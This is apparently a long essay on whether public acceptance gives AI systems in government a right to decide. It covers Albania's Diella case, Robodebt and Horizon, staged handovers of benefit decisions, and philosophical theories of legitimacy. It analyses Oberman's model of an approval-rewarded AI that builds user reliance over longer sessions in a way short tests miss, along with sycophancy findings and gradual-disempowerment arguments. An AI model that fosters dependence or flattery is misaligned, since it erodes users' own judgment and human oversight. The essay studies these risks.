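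Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and had given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the decision, which considers three grounds on which the court might have heard the case:

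- The court can review general rules, but these provisions concerned only the prime minister and created no new powers.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members were not a party to such a dispute.
- It can review the eligibility and appointment of constitutional office-holders, but Diella does not hold an office.

The government won, but the court's reasoning undercut its announcement. The court held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In its full reasons, summarised in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity and no ministry. The court in effect agreed with the opposition's argument that an algorithm can't be a minister, and this was one reason it could not review the appointment.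 Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes, but the court did not find that Diella works well or has a right to decide anything.

It is harder to establish what ordinary Albanians think of Diella. Rama's Socialist Party won its fourth election in a row in May 2025, but he made Diella a minister four months later, so the result is not evidence of what voters think of it. The opposition members who shouted down its presentation in parliament also disputed the election itself, and they would probably have objected to anything on Rama's programme that day. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice were used for Diella, has sued the government for using them beyond what she had agreed to, according to Startmag's *Why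 Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*. Her complaint is about her own rights, not how well the system handles tenders.

The government pressed on despite the court's reasons. On 17 November 2026, eight days after the court published them, the government used a video of Diella to present a new centralised procurement system, which it says will bring more transparency and less bureaucracy (JavaNews.al, *Më pak burokraci*, 2026). Rama said that everything will pass through Diella (Abc News, *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike*, 2026) and announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni" (24 Orë, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026).

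Diella's avatar in folk costume could thus make a process that officials control look free of them, which is the reverse of what nominal human review does. Whether Albanians would be right to accept Diella depends on facts the government could publish, such as how many tenders attract only one bidder, how prices compare with those before the change, and how often officials depart from the system's advice.

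### Acceptance by institutions and by the people affected

The time it took officials to change course varied enormously, and it did not follow the amount of harm.

| | Officials adopt the system | Affected people object publicly | Officials or courts reverse course | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | By January 2017 | November 2019 | About 4 years |
| Horizon | 1999 | By 2009 | December 2019 | About 20 years |
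| Boston start times | 6 December 2017 | Within days | 22 December 2017 | 16 days |

Boston's parents all learned their new school start times on the same night. They could compare them, fill a meeting and threaten to leave the city, and nobody had accused them of anything. Officials could also withdraw the plan easily because it would not take effect for nine months. The people pursued by Centrelink and the Post Office each received a private demand that implied they were careless or dishonest. They had to find one another before they could show that the fault was common, and by admitting it the institutions risked losing money, having convictions overturned and damaging their reputations.

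Officials accepted Robodebt and Horizon because they relied on cues that are usually sound, not because they were more gullible than the public. These cues included tax records, a supplier's assurances, an ombudsman's report and earlier convictions. But the cues were not independent. Several depended on what the department or the Post Office chose to disclose, so a judge and a minister could each be reassured by the other's acceptance when neither had examined the system.

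Affected people are not always the better judges. Inquiries investigate disasters, not complaints about systems that worked, so they are bound to find objectors who were right. In the benefit-claims example, the more accurate system refused more people and could easily have drawn more complaints.

The content of people's objections is more informative than the number of people who object. The Boston mother feared for her job prospects, a burden that officials could weigh against the benefit to teenagers but could not refute by checking the algorithm. But when a welfare claimant said she had earned nothing in March, or a subpostmaster said the cash had never existed, records could settle the claim. Centrelink could have picked a few hundred disputed debts at random, obtained the payslips from employers, and counted how many were real.

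## How acceptance could steer a gradual handover of control

Boston could drop its computed timetable because the old one was still in use, and Centrelink could go back to asking for payslips. An agency that has relied on AI for ten years may have no earlier method to go back to. Public acceptance can protect people from bad systems only if the public can refuse a system while the agency can still do without it.

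### Five steps of a handover

An agency such as HMRC could hand over its child benefit decisions in five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it | What encourages the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A caseworker asks an AI about a file | The caseworker | The advice is usually right, so the caseworker checks it less |
| Drafting | The AI writes the decision and the caseworker edits it | The caseworker and managers | Managers raise targets to match the faster pace |
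| Decision with review | The AI decides and the caseworker approves | Claimants, unions and ministers too | Caseworkers overturn little, so review looks wasteful |
| Decision without review | The AI decides alone | Claimants, courts and ministers | HMRC stops replacing caseworkers who leave |
| Lost capacity | Too few people can still decide a claim | Nobody, without years of rebuilding | – |

An agency can stop at any of these steps, or skip some. Robodebt went almost directly to automated demands.

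During the first two steps, the people who could refuse are mostly staff, and claimants may not know that anything has changed. Staff also have reasons to go along. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with coworkers who use AI before they compete with AI working alone. A team that relies heavily on AI could win the work if it is faster, even when its output reflects human values less well.

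If the research on staff management is a guide, public resistance should be strongest when the AI starts deciding alone. People in those studies objected to algorithms that made decisions but hardly at all to ones that gave advice. But by then a minister can point to years of reviewed decisions that caseworkers seldom overturned, and could use that record to remove the review even if caseworkers overturned so few because they had stopped checking.

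The last step in a handover of control could happen unannounced. HMRC, for example, would not tell the mother when the last person able to decide her claim by hand retired. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that each time an institution bypasses human judgment, it loses some of its ability to judge, until people still have votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to contest the AI's decisions. The paper has no data on how fast this would happen.

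### From taking advice to relying on it

Advice looks like the safest step because anyone can ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, tests this idea with a mathematical model of a person and an AI that can only send messages. Reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and each exchange changes it:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

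Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how much the latest message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

The table applies the formula to two hypothetical advisers. The person starts with no reliance on either, and δ is 0.05.

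| Exchanges | Plain adviser (η = 0.02) | Engaging adviser (η = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 54% |
| 20 | 22% | 64% |
| Long run | 29% | 67% |

The engaging adviser ends up steering two-thirds of the person's behaviour, although the person was free to ignore every message.

Oberman then works out the best strategy for an AI rewarded for the user's approval in each round. Building reliance increases the AI's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. A company that tested its assistant in short sessions could therefore miss the reliance that the same reward would produce over months of use.

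Limiting the AI's influence from outside restricts how much control the person can lose, and wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person rely on it. Neither measure undoes what the AI has already steered the person into.

People can also use advice to make a better plan of their own, an important response that the model leaves out. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman also measures power by what people could still secure if the AI sent the worst possible messages. By that measure, relying on an honest adviser reduces a person's power too, even if it leaves them better off overall. The model therefore shows how approval could reward growing dependence, but not how often this happens or whether the advice is bad.

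### More trust and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people feel about later steps. They started from principal-agent theory, which studies how someone (the principal) delegates work to someone else (the agent) they can't fully watch. They reasoned from this theory that the public might worry about being unable to do without the AI, challenge it, or see how it decides.

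They recruited 1,201 people in the UK through the survey site Prolific and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample resembled the UK population in age, sex and politics but was not drawn at random. Each person read three descriptions of how the government might work, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and the risk of releasing defendants on bail. For each topic, they were randomly assigned one of five versions.

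In one version, officials did the work, and in another, an AI did it faster and more cheaply. The other three described the same benefits but each added a problem. In the dependency version of the tax case, the authority had laid off so many auditors that nobody could find the cause of errors in self-employed people's returns. In the contestability version, officials approved the AI's assessments without checking them, the AI also handled the first round of objections, and people had to sue to get a human review. In the opacity version, the manufacturer refused to disclose how the system worked, and critics suspected it of favouring the wealthy.

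After each description, people rated how much they trusted the government and how much they felt that they and the country were losing control over important decisions. The table shows the average ratings, with loss of control on a seven-point scale.

| Description | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
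| AI, with benefits and dependency | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits and poor contestability | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits and opacity | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

People who read only about benefits trusted the government more but felt less in control. Reading about any one of the three problems more than cancelled the gain in trust. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

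Reading about AI's benefits also reduced demand for more of it. After reading about officials, 45.4% of people wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% after reading about a beneficial AI. (The paper also gives 45.4% for a second measure, so one of the figures may be an error.) Wuttke and colleagues think the AI in the description had largely met the demand. If so, people want a certain amount of AI in government, and their support for expanding it falls as they approach that amount. This could slow a handover of control even if nothing goes wrong.

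The rise in trust is less impressive than it looks, because the officials in the comparison were slow and made careless mistakes. One of the two questions about trust asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people who had just read that an AI was quick would naturally agree more. Reading about a well-staffed tax office might have raised their trust as much.

The warnings also described more than risks. In the tax case, the dependency version included errors that had already happened and experts who called the situation dangerous. Nobody read about a human tax office with the same faults, such as one where officials rejected objections without reading them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reaction was to AI. It does show that people care about these faults and that the benefits of AI don't make up for them.

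### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues fear a pattern they call "failure by success". Early gains in speed and cost win public support, which encourages wider use. As use spreads, the public learns what it has given up, and trust in both the system and the government falls.

The experiment tested this sequence only indirectly, because it compared people who read different descriptions on the same day. Outside the experiment, people might learn about the problems over years and get used to them, or never learn about them. Respondents reacted to dependency because the researchers described it, whereas a real tax authority has little reason to announce that it can no longer find its own errors.

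The timing matters because the dependency version describes an agency that can hardly go back. Suppose HMRC has 500 caseworkers who can decide claims unaided and would need 400 to run the system without AI. If 10% leave each year and HMRC doesn't replace them, then

years until HMRC can't switch back = ln(400 ÷ 500) ÷ ln(1 − 0.10) = 2.1

HMRC would have 328 such caseworkers after four years, about as long as Australia took to concede that Robodebt's debts were unlawful. It would have 61 after twenty years, about as long as the Post Office used Horizon before losing in the High Court. Even the caseworkers who stayed would be out of practice. In this example, the public would have to notice the problem and force a change within about two years to avoid long and expensive rebuilding.

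### Disapproving of AI and using it anyway

People can also show acceptance through their actions, which often differ from what they tell researchers. In the 2026 survey of American job seekers, willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring was higher than belief that AI hiring is legitimate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that surveys find the public divided about AI's effects on jobs, trust and government, while chatbots are becoming part of everyday communication, education and searching for information.

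It can be rational to use AI while opposing its spread. A job seeker who thinks AI is ruining recruitment may still use it to write applications because other applicants do. Refusing would lose them an interview and change nothing about recruitment. But each person who gives in makes it harder for others to refuse, so the public can oppose a handover in polls while contributing to it every day.

The two kinds of acceptance, usage and attitudes, also take effect at different speeds. When caseworkers use an AI tool, managers see the time saved within weeks and can plan next year's staffing around it. Disapproval has to pass through elections, courts or campaigns before it changes anything. So usage is likely to have more influence on the early steps, and attitudes on the later ones.

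Neither acceptance nor refusal of AI is a reliable sign of alignment. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that Sharma and colleagues judged potentially disempowering, so heavy use and high ratings can accompany harm. In Park and colleagues' study, the people who wouldn't let an AI adviser act for them were about equally wary of all the advisers, so their refusal was not a sign that a particular adviser was misaligned.

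### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think a series of handovers like this could end with people losing control of their civilisation, even without an AI rebellion or a sudden seizure of power. They made the argument in January 2025 and restated it later that year in a machine-learning conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

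1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
2. AI becomes able to do most of what these institutions need from people, often better and more cheaply.
3. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people, and those that refuse lose ground to those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.
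5. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in others. A state could use AI to influence culture and opinion, and so make it harder for citizens to organise.
6. People lose influence everywhere at once and can't get it back, which could end in extinction or something similar.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, made the first point in an interview: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, praises a similar point about culture. In the past, ideas that left people unable to support themselves could not spread far, and AI could remove that limit.

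If Duvenaud is right about history, child benefit is partly an investment in future workers and taxpayers. A government that did not need workers or taxpayers might still pay it, because voters demand it or because ministers care about children. Duvenaud's argument shows that one reason for treating people well would weaken, but not that the other reasons would fail. Public acceptance would matter more, since voters' demands would have to replace the state's economic interest.

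The word "permanent" also needs support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while remaining able to change the goals and rules or take the authority back. By this standard, HMRC's claimants would not be disempowered just because an AI decided their claims. They would be closer to disempowerment if nobody could run the benefit without the AI, even if Parliament could still pass a law against it.

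### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

"Gradual Disempowerment" claims that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep people from losing power. This is the most disputed part of its argument. Critics, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, reply that people with truly aligned AI systems would use them to avoid losing power. Shareholders could ask their AI whether a proposed reorganisation would leave them without control of the company, and vote it down if so. Ministers would have the same reason to ask. For everybody to lose power, all these people would have to ignore good advice about their own interests.

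Duvenaud partly agrees. He accepts that AI agents aligned with a person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem for them, and says that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or an extension of the alignment problem.

Defenders of the argument answer that competition could defeat even people who get good advice. Suppose two firms each have an aligned AI. The first firm's owners ask their AI to make the firm as powerful as possible. The second firm's owners ask for the same thing but also require that humans stay in charge. If human decisions take days and AI decisions take seconds, the first firm may win, but its owners will have given up control to do it. Critics ask why only one firm should survive, and why the winning owners would not foresee this loss of control.

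Whether people stay in charge depends largely on how much profit firms lose by keeping them there, and neither side of the debate has an estimate of that loss. Many firms could afford human control if it cut their profits by 1%, and a law could require it of the rest. If it cut profits by 90%, owners would need an agreement that covers nearly all their rivals, including foreign ones.

Some critics expect AI to concentrate power in the hands of a few people instead of taking it from everyone. This difference would matter a great deal for humanity's survival, but less for the mother on child benefit, because those few people would not need her labour or taxes either.

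Her position also shows a limit of the reply about advice. A perfectly aligned assistant could warn her that HMRC was becoming dependent on a bad system, but she would still have only one vote. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* grants that such assistants would help, but argues that people would also need institutions, such as a state aligned with empowering its citizens. People would have to want the warning too, and the studies of sycophancy suggest that many would rate an assistant higher if it told them not to worry.

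### Public resistance

Jedlička instead finds it unrealistic that the argument's feedback loops all make matters worse while the public mostly looks on, because disruptive technology has often met organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data.

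Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's responses to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. Predictions that AI will disempower people could then help prevent that outcome. Jedlička doubts that a handover would be uniform across the world, because countries differ in their laws and institutions. A country that kept its human caseworkers would give others a working example to copy.

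This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the machines, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. Some people will also defend AI because they work for the industry or have become attached to a chatbot.

People can also resist the wrong systems. Jedlička observes that when companies lay people off, whether AI was the cause matters less than whom the public blames. A movement based on such blame could bring down a benefits system that pays families correctly and leave alone a bad one that nobody has heard of. Resistance would then slow AI in general, but to improve the systems people live under, it has to fall more heavily on the misaligned ones.

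*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility that societies' ways of correcting their institutions are already weak, which would be a problem for both sides. If people can't agree on basic facts, they may fail to recognise a misaligned system or to coordinate against it.

### When AI changes the standards people judge it by

The discussion so far has treated people's aims as a fixed standard for judging AI systems, but Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that those aims can change. Trust calibration, or matching people's trust to how trustworthy a system is, needs a stable standard of trustworthiness. An AI that changes its users' beliefs, preferences or goals also changes the standard they use to judge it.

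Benk and Sokol illustrate a related problem with a hiker who reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the AI about distance, but distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about, and the AI answered without addressing that.

The same thing could happen to a whole public. Suppose 60 in 100 claimants want to be able to speak to a caseworker, and HMRC replaces its caseworkers with an AI. Ten years later only 20 in 100 want this, because many claimants have forgotten what it was like or never knew. The system now suits 80 in 100 claimants instead of 40, without having improved. Acceptance would rise, and so would alignment if it were measured by surveying current preferences.

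Not every such change should count as manipulation. Some claimants may have found that they don't miss waiting on the phone. Benk and Sokol point out that people often form their preferences while making a decision, so there may be no original set of aims to protect. But if the AI itself persuaded people that caseworkers were unnecessary, their approval is weak evidence that the AI was right. Benk and Sokol rely on argument rather than measurement, and nobody yet knows how far AI shifts public standards. The experiments with sycophantic chatbots, which made people surer that they were in the right, show that AI can shift private standards.

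### Accepting too early and refusing too long

Refusing a good system also does harm, which people who worry about a handover can easily forget. In the earlier example with 100,000 benefit claims, System X made 13,000 errors and System Y made 3,000. If those claims cover a year, keeping X instead of Y causes 10,000 extra errors annually, and in 2,000 of them, an eligible person doesn't get their money. These people would blame X, if they blamed anything, and would never learn that a better system had been available.

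Handing over decisions also doesn't always mean losing control over what matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Most parents care about being paid the right amount on time and having mistakes corrected. If an AI did this more reliably than caseworkers did, parents could have more control over their household budgets than before.

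Suppose HMRC currently uses X and doesn't know whether a new system is as good as Y or much worse, making 33,000 errors a year. It can hand over now, or run a one-year trial that will reveal the answer. Waiting costs 10,000 errors if the new system is good. Handing over now costs 20,000 errors a year if it is bad, for as many years as it takes to reverse. If p is the chance that the system is good and n is the number of years needed to reverse a mistake, handing over now is better only if

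p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000 × n

| Years needed to reverse a mistake | How sure HMRC should be that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 67% |
| 4, as with Robodebt | More than 89% |
| 20, as with Horizon | More than 98% |

People should ask for more evidence before they accept a system if the change would be harder to reverse. In the handover described earlier, familiarity and a good record tend to make each step easier to accept, even as the loss of staff makes it harder to reverse. An agency that kept enough trained caseworkers to switch back within a year could reasonably adopt a promising system much sooner than one that had let them go.

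Waiting is the better choice in this calculation only because the trial settles the question. If a year's delay produces no new evidence, HMRC will face the same choice next year, and if the system was good, families will have suffered another 10,000 avoidable errors. A public that rejects every system labelled AI, whatever the trials find, would suffer those errors every year without getting any better at telling good systems from bad ones.

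## Whether acceptance or alignment gives a right to decide

Even if a trial made HMRC almost certain that a new benefits system was better than the old one, HMRC might not have the right to let it decide, especially if most claimants objected.

Systems X and Y from the earlier example are hard cases. X makes 13,000 errors a year and Y makes 3,000, but X pays more people, so suppose that most claimants accept X and reject Y. The table shows what follows from the main accounts of what gives someone a right to decide.

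| Source of the right | Y: accurate but rejected | X: inaccurate but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The public's belief in it | No right | A right |
| Good results | A right | No right, at least once Y is available |
| Consent | No right | A right only if people knew about the errors and could refuse |
| Reasons that no reasonable person would reject | Easy to defend against X | Hard to defend |
| Democratic authorisation | Depends on who authorised it, and how | Depends on who authorised it, and how |

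### What legitimacy is not

Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers confuse legitimacy with public belief. They point out that someone who calls police facial recognition illegitimate is not making a claim about other people's opinions. People who believe HMRC has the right to decide also think it meets some standard, and counting those people doesn't show what the standard is or whether HMRC meets it.

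Some of these writers may only want to study belief, as Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge. Abiri's sociological sense of "legitimacy" is useful for predicting whether people will cooperate. It can't establish whether they should, because if public belief were enough, HMRC could gain a right to use X through good advertising.

Other writers tie legitimacy to accuracy, fairness, efficiency or expertise. Stone and Mittelstadt reply with the example of a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. You might manage the friend's money far better, but that doesn't entitle you to do so. Legitimacy concerns who may hold power, which is a separate question from how accurately or fairly they use it.

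An institution that holds power illegitimately can still be right to act. Apartheid South Africa had no right to govern, but it had good reason to enforce its law against murder. Similarly, Y could be worth running because it prevents so many errors, even if HMRC had no right to introduce it.

### When better decisions give authority

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives results a much larger role. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority must serve the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

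- People act more in line with the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't.
- On the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its decisions on those same reasons.

The mother already has reason to claim exactly the child benefit the law gives her. If Y works this out correctly more often than she does, she does better to accept its answer. Y meets the second condition because she gives up little by not calculating the benefit herself. An AI that chose her career might fail that condition even if it chose well. A system that HMRC had tuned only to save money would fail the third condition.

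X is a difficult case for this theory. If all 100,000 claimants decided their own claims and everyone claimed the money, they would make 20,000 errors, so X would still do better overall. Ruling out X requires the stricter version that Stone and Mittelstadt describe, in which power is legitimate only if no feasible alternative would achieve its ends better.

It is also unclear whether an authority needs its subjects to believe it is legitimate. Kirby finds support for both answers in Raz. In one passage, Raz writes that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", because people can't reliably follow an authority they can't identify. Elsewhere he holds that a government with sound principles keeps its authority over citizens who mistakenly dispute them, and that we have governments partly because of Nazis and religious extremists. Kirby argues that Raz has to choose.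 Requiring belief lets people rely on their own judgment about whom to obey, but it removes the government's authority over anyone who sincerely disagrees.

The choice is less painful for benefits than for Kirby's examples, such as abortion and religion, where long inquiry has not ended disagreement. An auditor can check how many eligible people Y refuses. If HMRC published the audits, claimants could find out that Y was accurate, even if many never looked.

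An essay in Forethought's newsletter applies the argument from results to the largest moral decisions. It proposes handing these decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions, because they would be more likely than humans to reach the right answers and less likely to make catastrophic mistakes.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that doing better by following someone is a reason "of the wrong kind" for granting them authority. The friend who invests badly has good reason to take your advice but doesn't owe you obedience. A tax authority claims obedience, so Raz's theory has to explain why benefits are different from a friend's savings. One answer is that taxpayers fund benefits, so the amount is not the mother's private business. But that is a reason for the public to decide, and it doesn't yet show that the most accurate decision-maker may decide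 for them.

### Why a good decision can still wrong people

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues for democratic authorisation. When some people have power over others, they threaten the others' freedom, equal standing and ability to govern themselves together. Good enough results can outweigh these objections but still leave a "moral residue". To remove it, the people subject to the power must authorise those who hold it, limit what they may do and be able to replace them.

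On this view, a decision can wrong people other than the person who receives it. Suppose HMRC let a software company write good new rules on who counts as having emigrated. A family that really had emigrated might have no complaint about losing its payments, but everyone else would have grounds to complain that the company had made a decision that belonged to them. Survey questions about how fairly a system treated one claimant can miss this complaint.

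Authorisation also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to choose and deputise 100 litter constables, and the system keeps no record of its choices. The next day none of the constables can prove their authority, so their orders give nobody a reason to obey. Lazar concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power are using it legitimately. Citizens need enough information to judge the system, but not an explanation of every decision.

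*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies to AI the philosopher Thomas Christiano's principle that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. People governed by a far more capable AI might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that authorisation has to be conditional. If nobody felt qualified to overrule a superintelligent adviser, people could no longer in practice withdraw their authorisation.

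In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by those most likely to decide correctly, don't apply when the ruler is an AI. Donahue objects instead that such rule would deny a people the chance to achieve anything morally worthwhile together. This objection has little force against letting Y check whether a family has emigrated, but more against letting an AI decide what a society owes its children.

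Defenders of the democratic view should admit that if HMRC kept X until Parliament had debated Y, 2,000 more eligible people would be refused in each year of delay. Stone and Mittelstadt say that, in theory, we must simply accept inaccuracy for the sake of legitimate power. But their South African example suggests that HMRC could use Y while it sought authorisation, as long as it didn't treat Y's accuracy as a substitute.

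### When consent counts

Consent seems the easiest way for public acceptance to give an AI system a right to decide, because people who agree to let it decide are using their own freedom. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that consent counts only if people are informed and have a reasonable alternative.

The first condition isn't met if claimants are deceived. If they accept X because a caseworker signed their letters, but no caseworker read their files, they agreed to a review that didn't happen. Withholding information can have the same effect. Claimants who don't know that X wrongly refuses 3,000 eligible people a year have not consented to that risk.

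People may have no alternative because there is only one provider, because every provider uses similar software, or because the only one that doesn't is too far away. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poorer people usually have fewer alternatives. Their apparent consent is therefore less likely to be valid, although they may accept the system as readily as anyone.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) uses the example of an AI personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily buy meat another way, nobody has coerced them. But if shopping through that assistant has become the standard, the people who set its rules are restricting what its owner can eat, which can be coercive. A choice of assistants would solve the problem for shopping, but it wouldn't help the mother, who has only one tax authority.

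An AI can also create agreement by changing what people want, as with claimants who have forgotten what it was like to have a caseworker. Lazar counts shaping people's beliefs and desires as a form of power, which itself needs justifying. The resulting approval can't have authorized the influence that produced it. This doesn't invalidate every preference that AI has influenced. One reasonable test is whether people would keep a preference after learning how they came to have it.

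Lazar argues that consent also has to be current, because people can withdraw it. If HMRC no longer has the staff to decide claims without AI, claimants who change their minds can't change the system. Even perfect consent from X's claimants would leave out the taxpayers who fund its 10,000 wrongful payments. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best make systems legitimate where little is at stake.

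### Public reason and democratic authorisation

Under public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, the legitimacy of power depends on whether it can be justified to people, not on whether they actually agree to it. Power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, and if those essentials are defended with reasons that people of different religions and moral outlooks can share. Y's unpopularity would not count against its legitimacy if claimants had no reasonable objection to it.

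Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that this test can settle the detailed choices that go into an automated system. Suppose a third system, Z, refuses 500 eligible people and pays 6,000 ineligible ones, compared with 1,000 and 2,000 for Y. Then

extra wrongful payments under Z ÷ wrongful refusals avoided = (6,000 − 2,000) ÷ (1,000 − 500) = 8

Any reasonable person could see that X is worse than Y, because X makes more errors of both kinds. But Z is better only if refusing one eligible person does more harm than paying eight ineligible ones. Reasonable people can disagree about that, and shared principles such as equal rights don't settle it.

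A vote can give a right to decide. Democratic authorisation gives each person equal influence over the decision, and Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about it. They answer three objections. Voters can act through representatives, provided that voters choose them, have some control over their policies and can contest their actions. Experts can still make the technical decisions, just as insurers set premiums within limits that legislators have authorised. Unequal wealth and education give some people more influence than others, but an imperfect process can still confer some legitimacy.

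They don't require a vote on every new program. An employer that already has the legal power to hire may not need further authorisation to screen applicants with software. Further authorisation is needed when automation gives power to someone new, such as a supplier, or changes the kind of power an official has.

Steingrüber and Baum are less confident, because any voting procedure rests on values that some people might reasonably reject and so needs its own justification. They also worry that people with very different values would agree on too little to guide an AI. This second worry applies more to unanimous agreement than to majority voting, which can settle the number for Y and Z even if 40% disagree. The losing side then needs a reason to accept the result, such as the chance to reverse it at a later election.

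### The content of a decision and the person who makes it

German constitutional law separates two requirements that people tend to conflate when they argue over results and authorisation. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that an act of government should ideally have both substantive and personal legitimacy. Substantive legitimacy requires the act's content to rest on a decision by the legislature, and any interference with freedom or property needs explicit statutory permission. Personal legitimacy requires the person who acts to hold office through a chain of appointments that leads back through the government and parliament to the voters.

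Robodebt shows why a lawful appointment is not enough without a legal basis for the decision. Its officials held their posts lawfully, but the law gave them no basis for claiming debts from averaged income. An AI that applied a statute perfectly would have the opposite problem, because no lawfully appointed official would have made the decision. A caseworker who approves the AI's decisions might fill that gap, but it would be hard to say that the caseworker had decided anything after a ten-second glance. German law allows private bodies to exercise public powers in exceptional cases, for reasons such as superior expertise. By analogy, an AI's accuracy could help to justify an exception, but the legislature would still have to grant it.

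Personal legitimacy matters most where a statute leaves room for judgment. Engel reports a test of four language models on three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the dilemmas, Claude rarely chose the sacrifice, while the other three models usually did. Instructions to reason from different moral principles changed Gemini's answers considerably but Llama's very little. A ministry that let a model fill gaps in the law could therefore settle a moral question by its choice of supplier, without anyone voting on it.

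### What surveys of acceptance can tell us

Abiri holds that legitimacy consists of the public's belief, so a good survey measures it directly if it asks the right question. Abiri observes that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on posts, can make people more comfortable with how Meta moderates speech without showing why Meta should have that power. Most of the experiments asked about fairness or trust, so they don't show whether people think the decision-maker should have the power to decide.

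If legitimacy depends on results, acceptance is at most evidence of it. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss, shows when that evidence would be strong. Suppose each person independently has a 51% chance of judging correctly whether a system is aligned. The majority in a group of 101 will be right about 58% of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is only 49%, the majority in the larger group will be right about 2% of the time. These figures hold only if people judge independently. If everyone relies on the same signature at the bottom of a letter, asking 10,001 people provides little more information than asking one.

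Answering a survey is neither an act of consent nor an act of democratic authorisation. A person who rates a vignette as acceptable has not agreed to anything, and a poll, unlike an election, binds nobody. Surveys can still show whether the conditions for consent or authorisation hold, such as whether claimants know that a computer decided and whether they think they could have refused. Lazar argues that people who can't tell whether an institution treats them as equals are not being treated as equals, but that a mistaken belief in unequal treatment doesn't by itself make the treatment unequal. A survey that tested what people could find out would therefore be more useful to Lazar than one that asked whether they approved.

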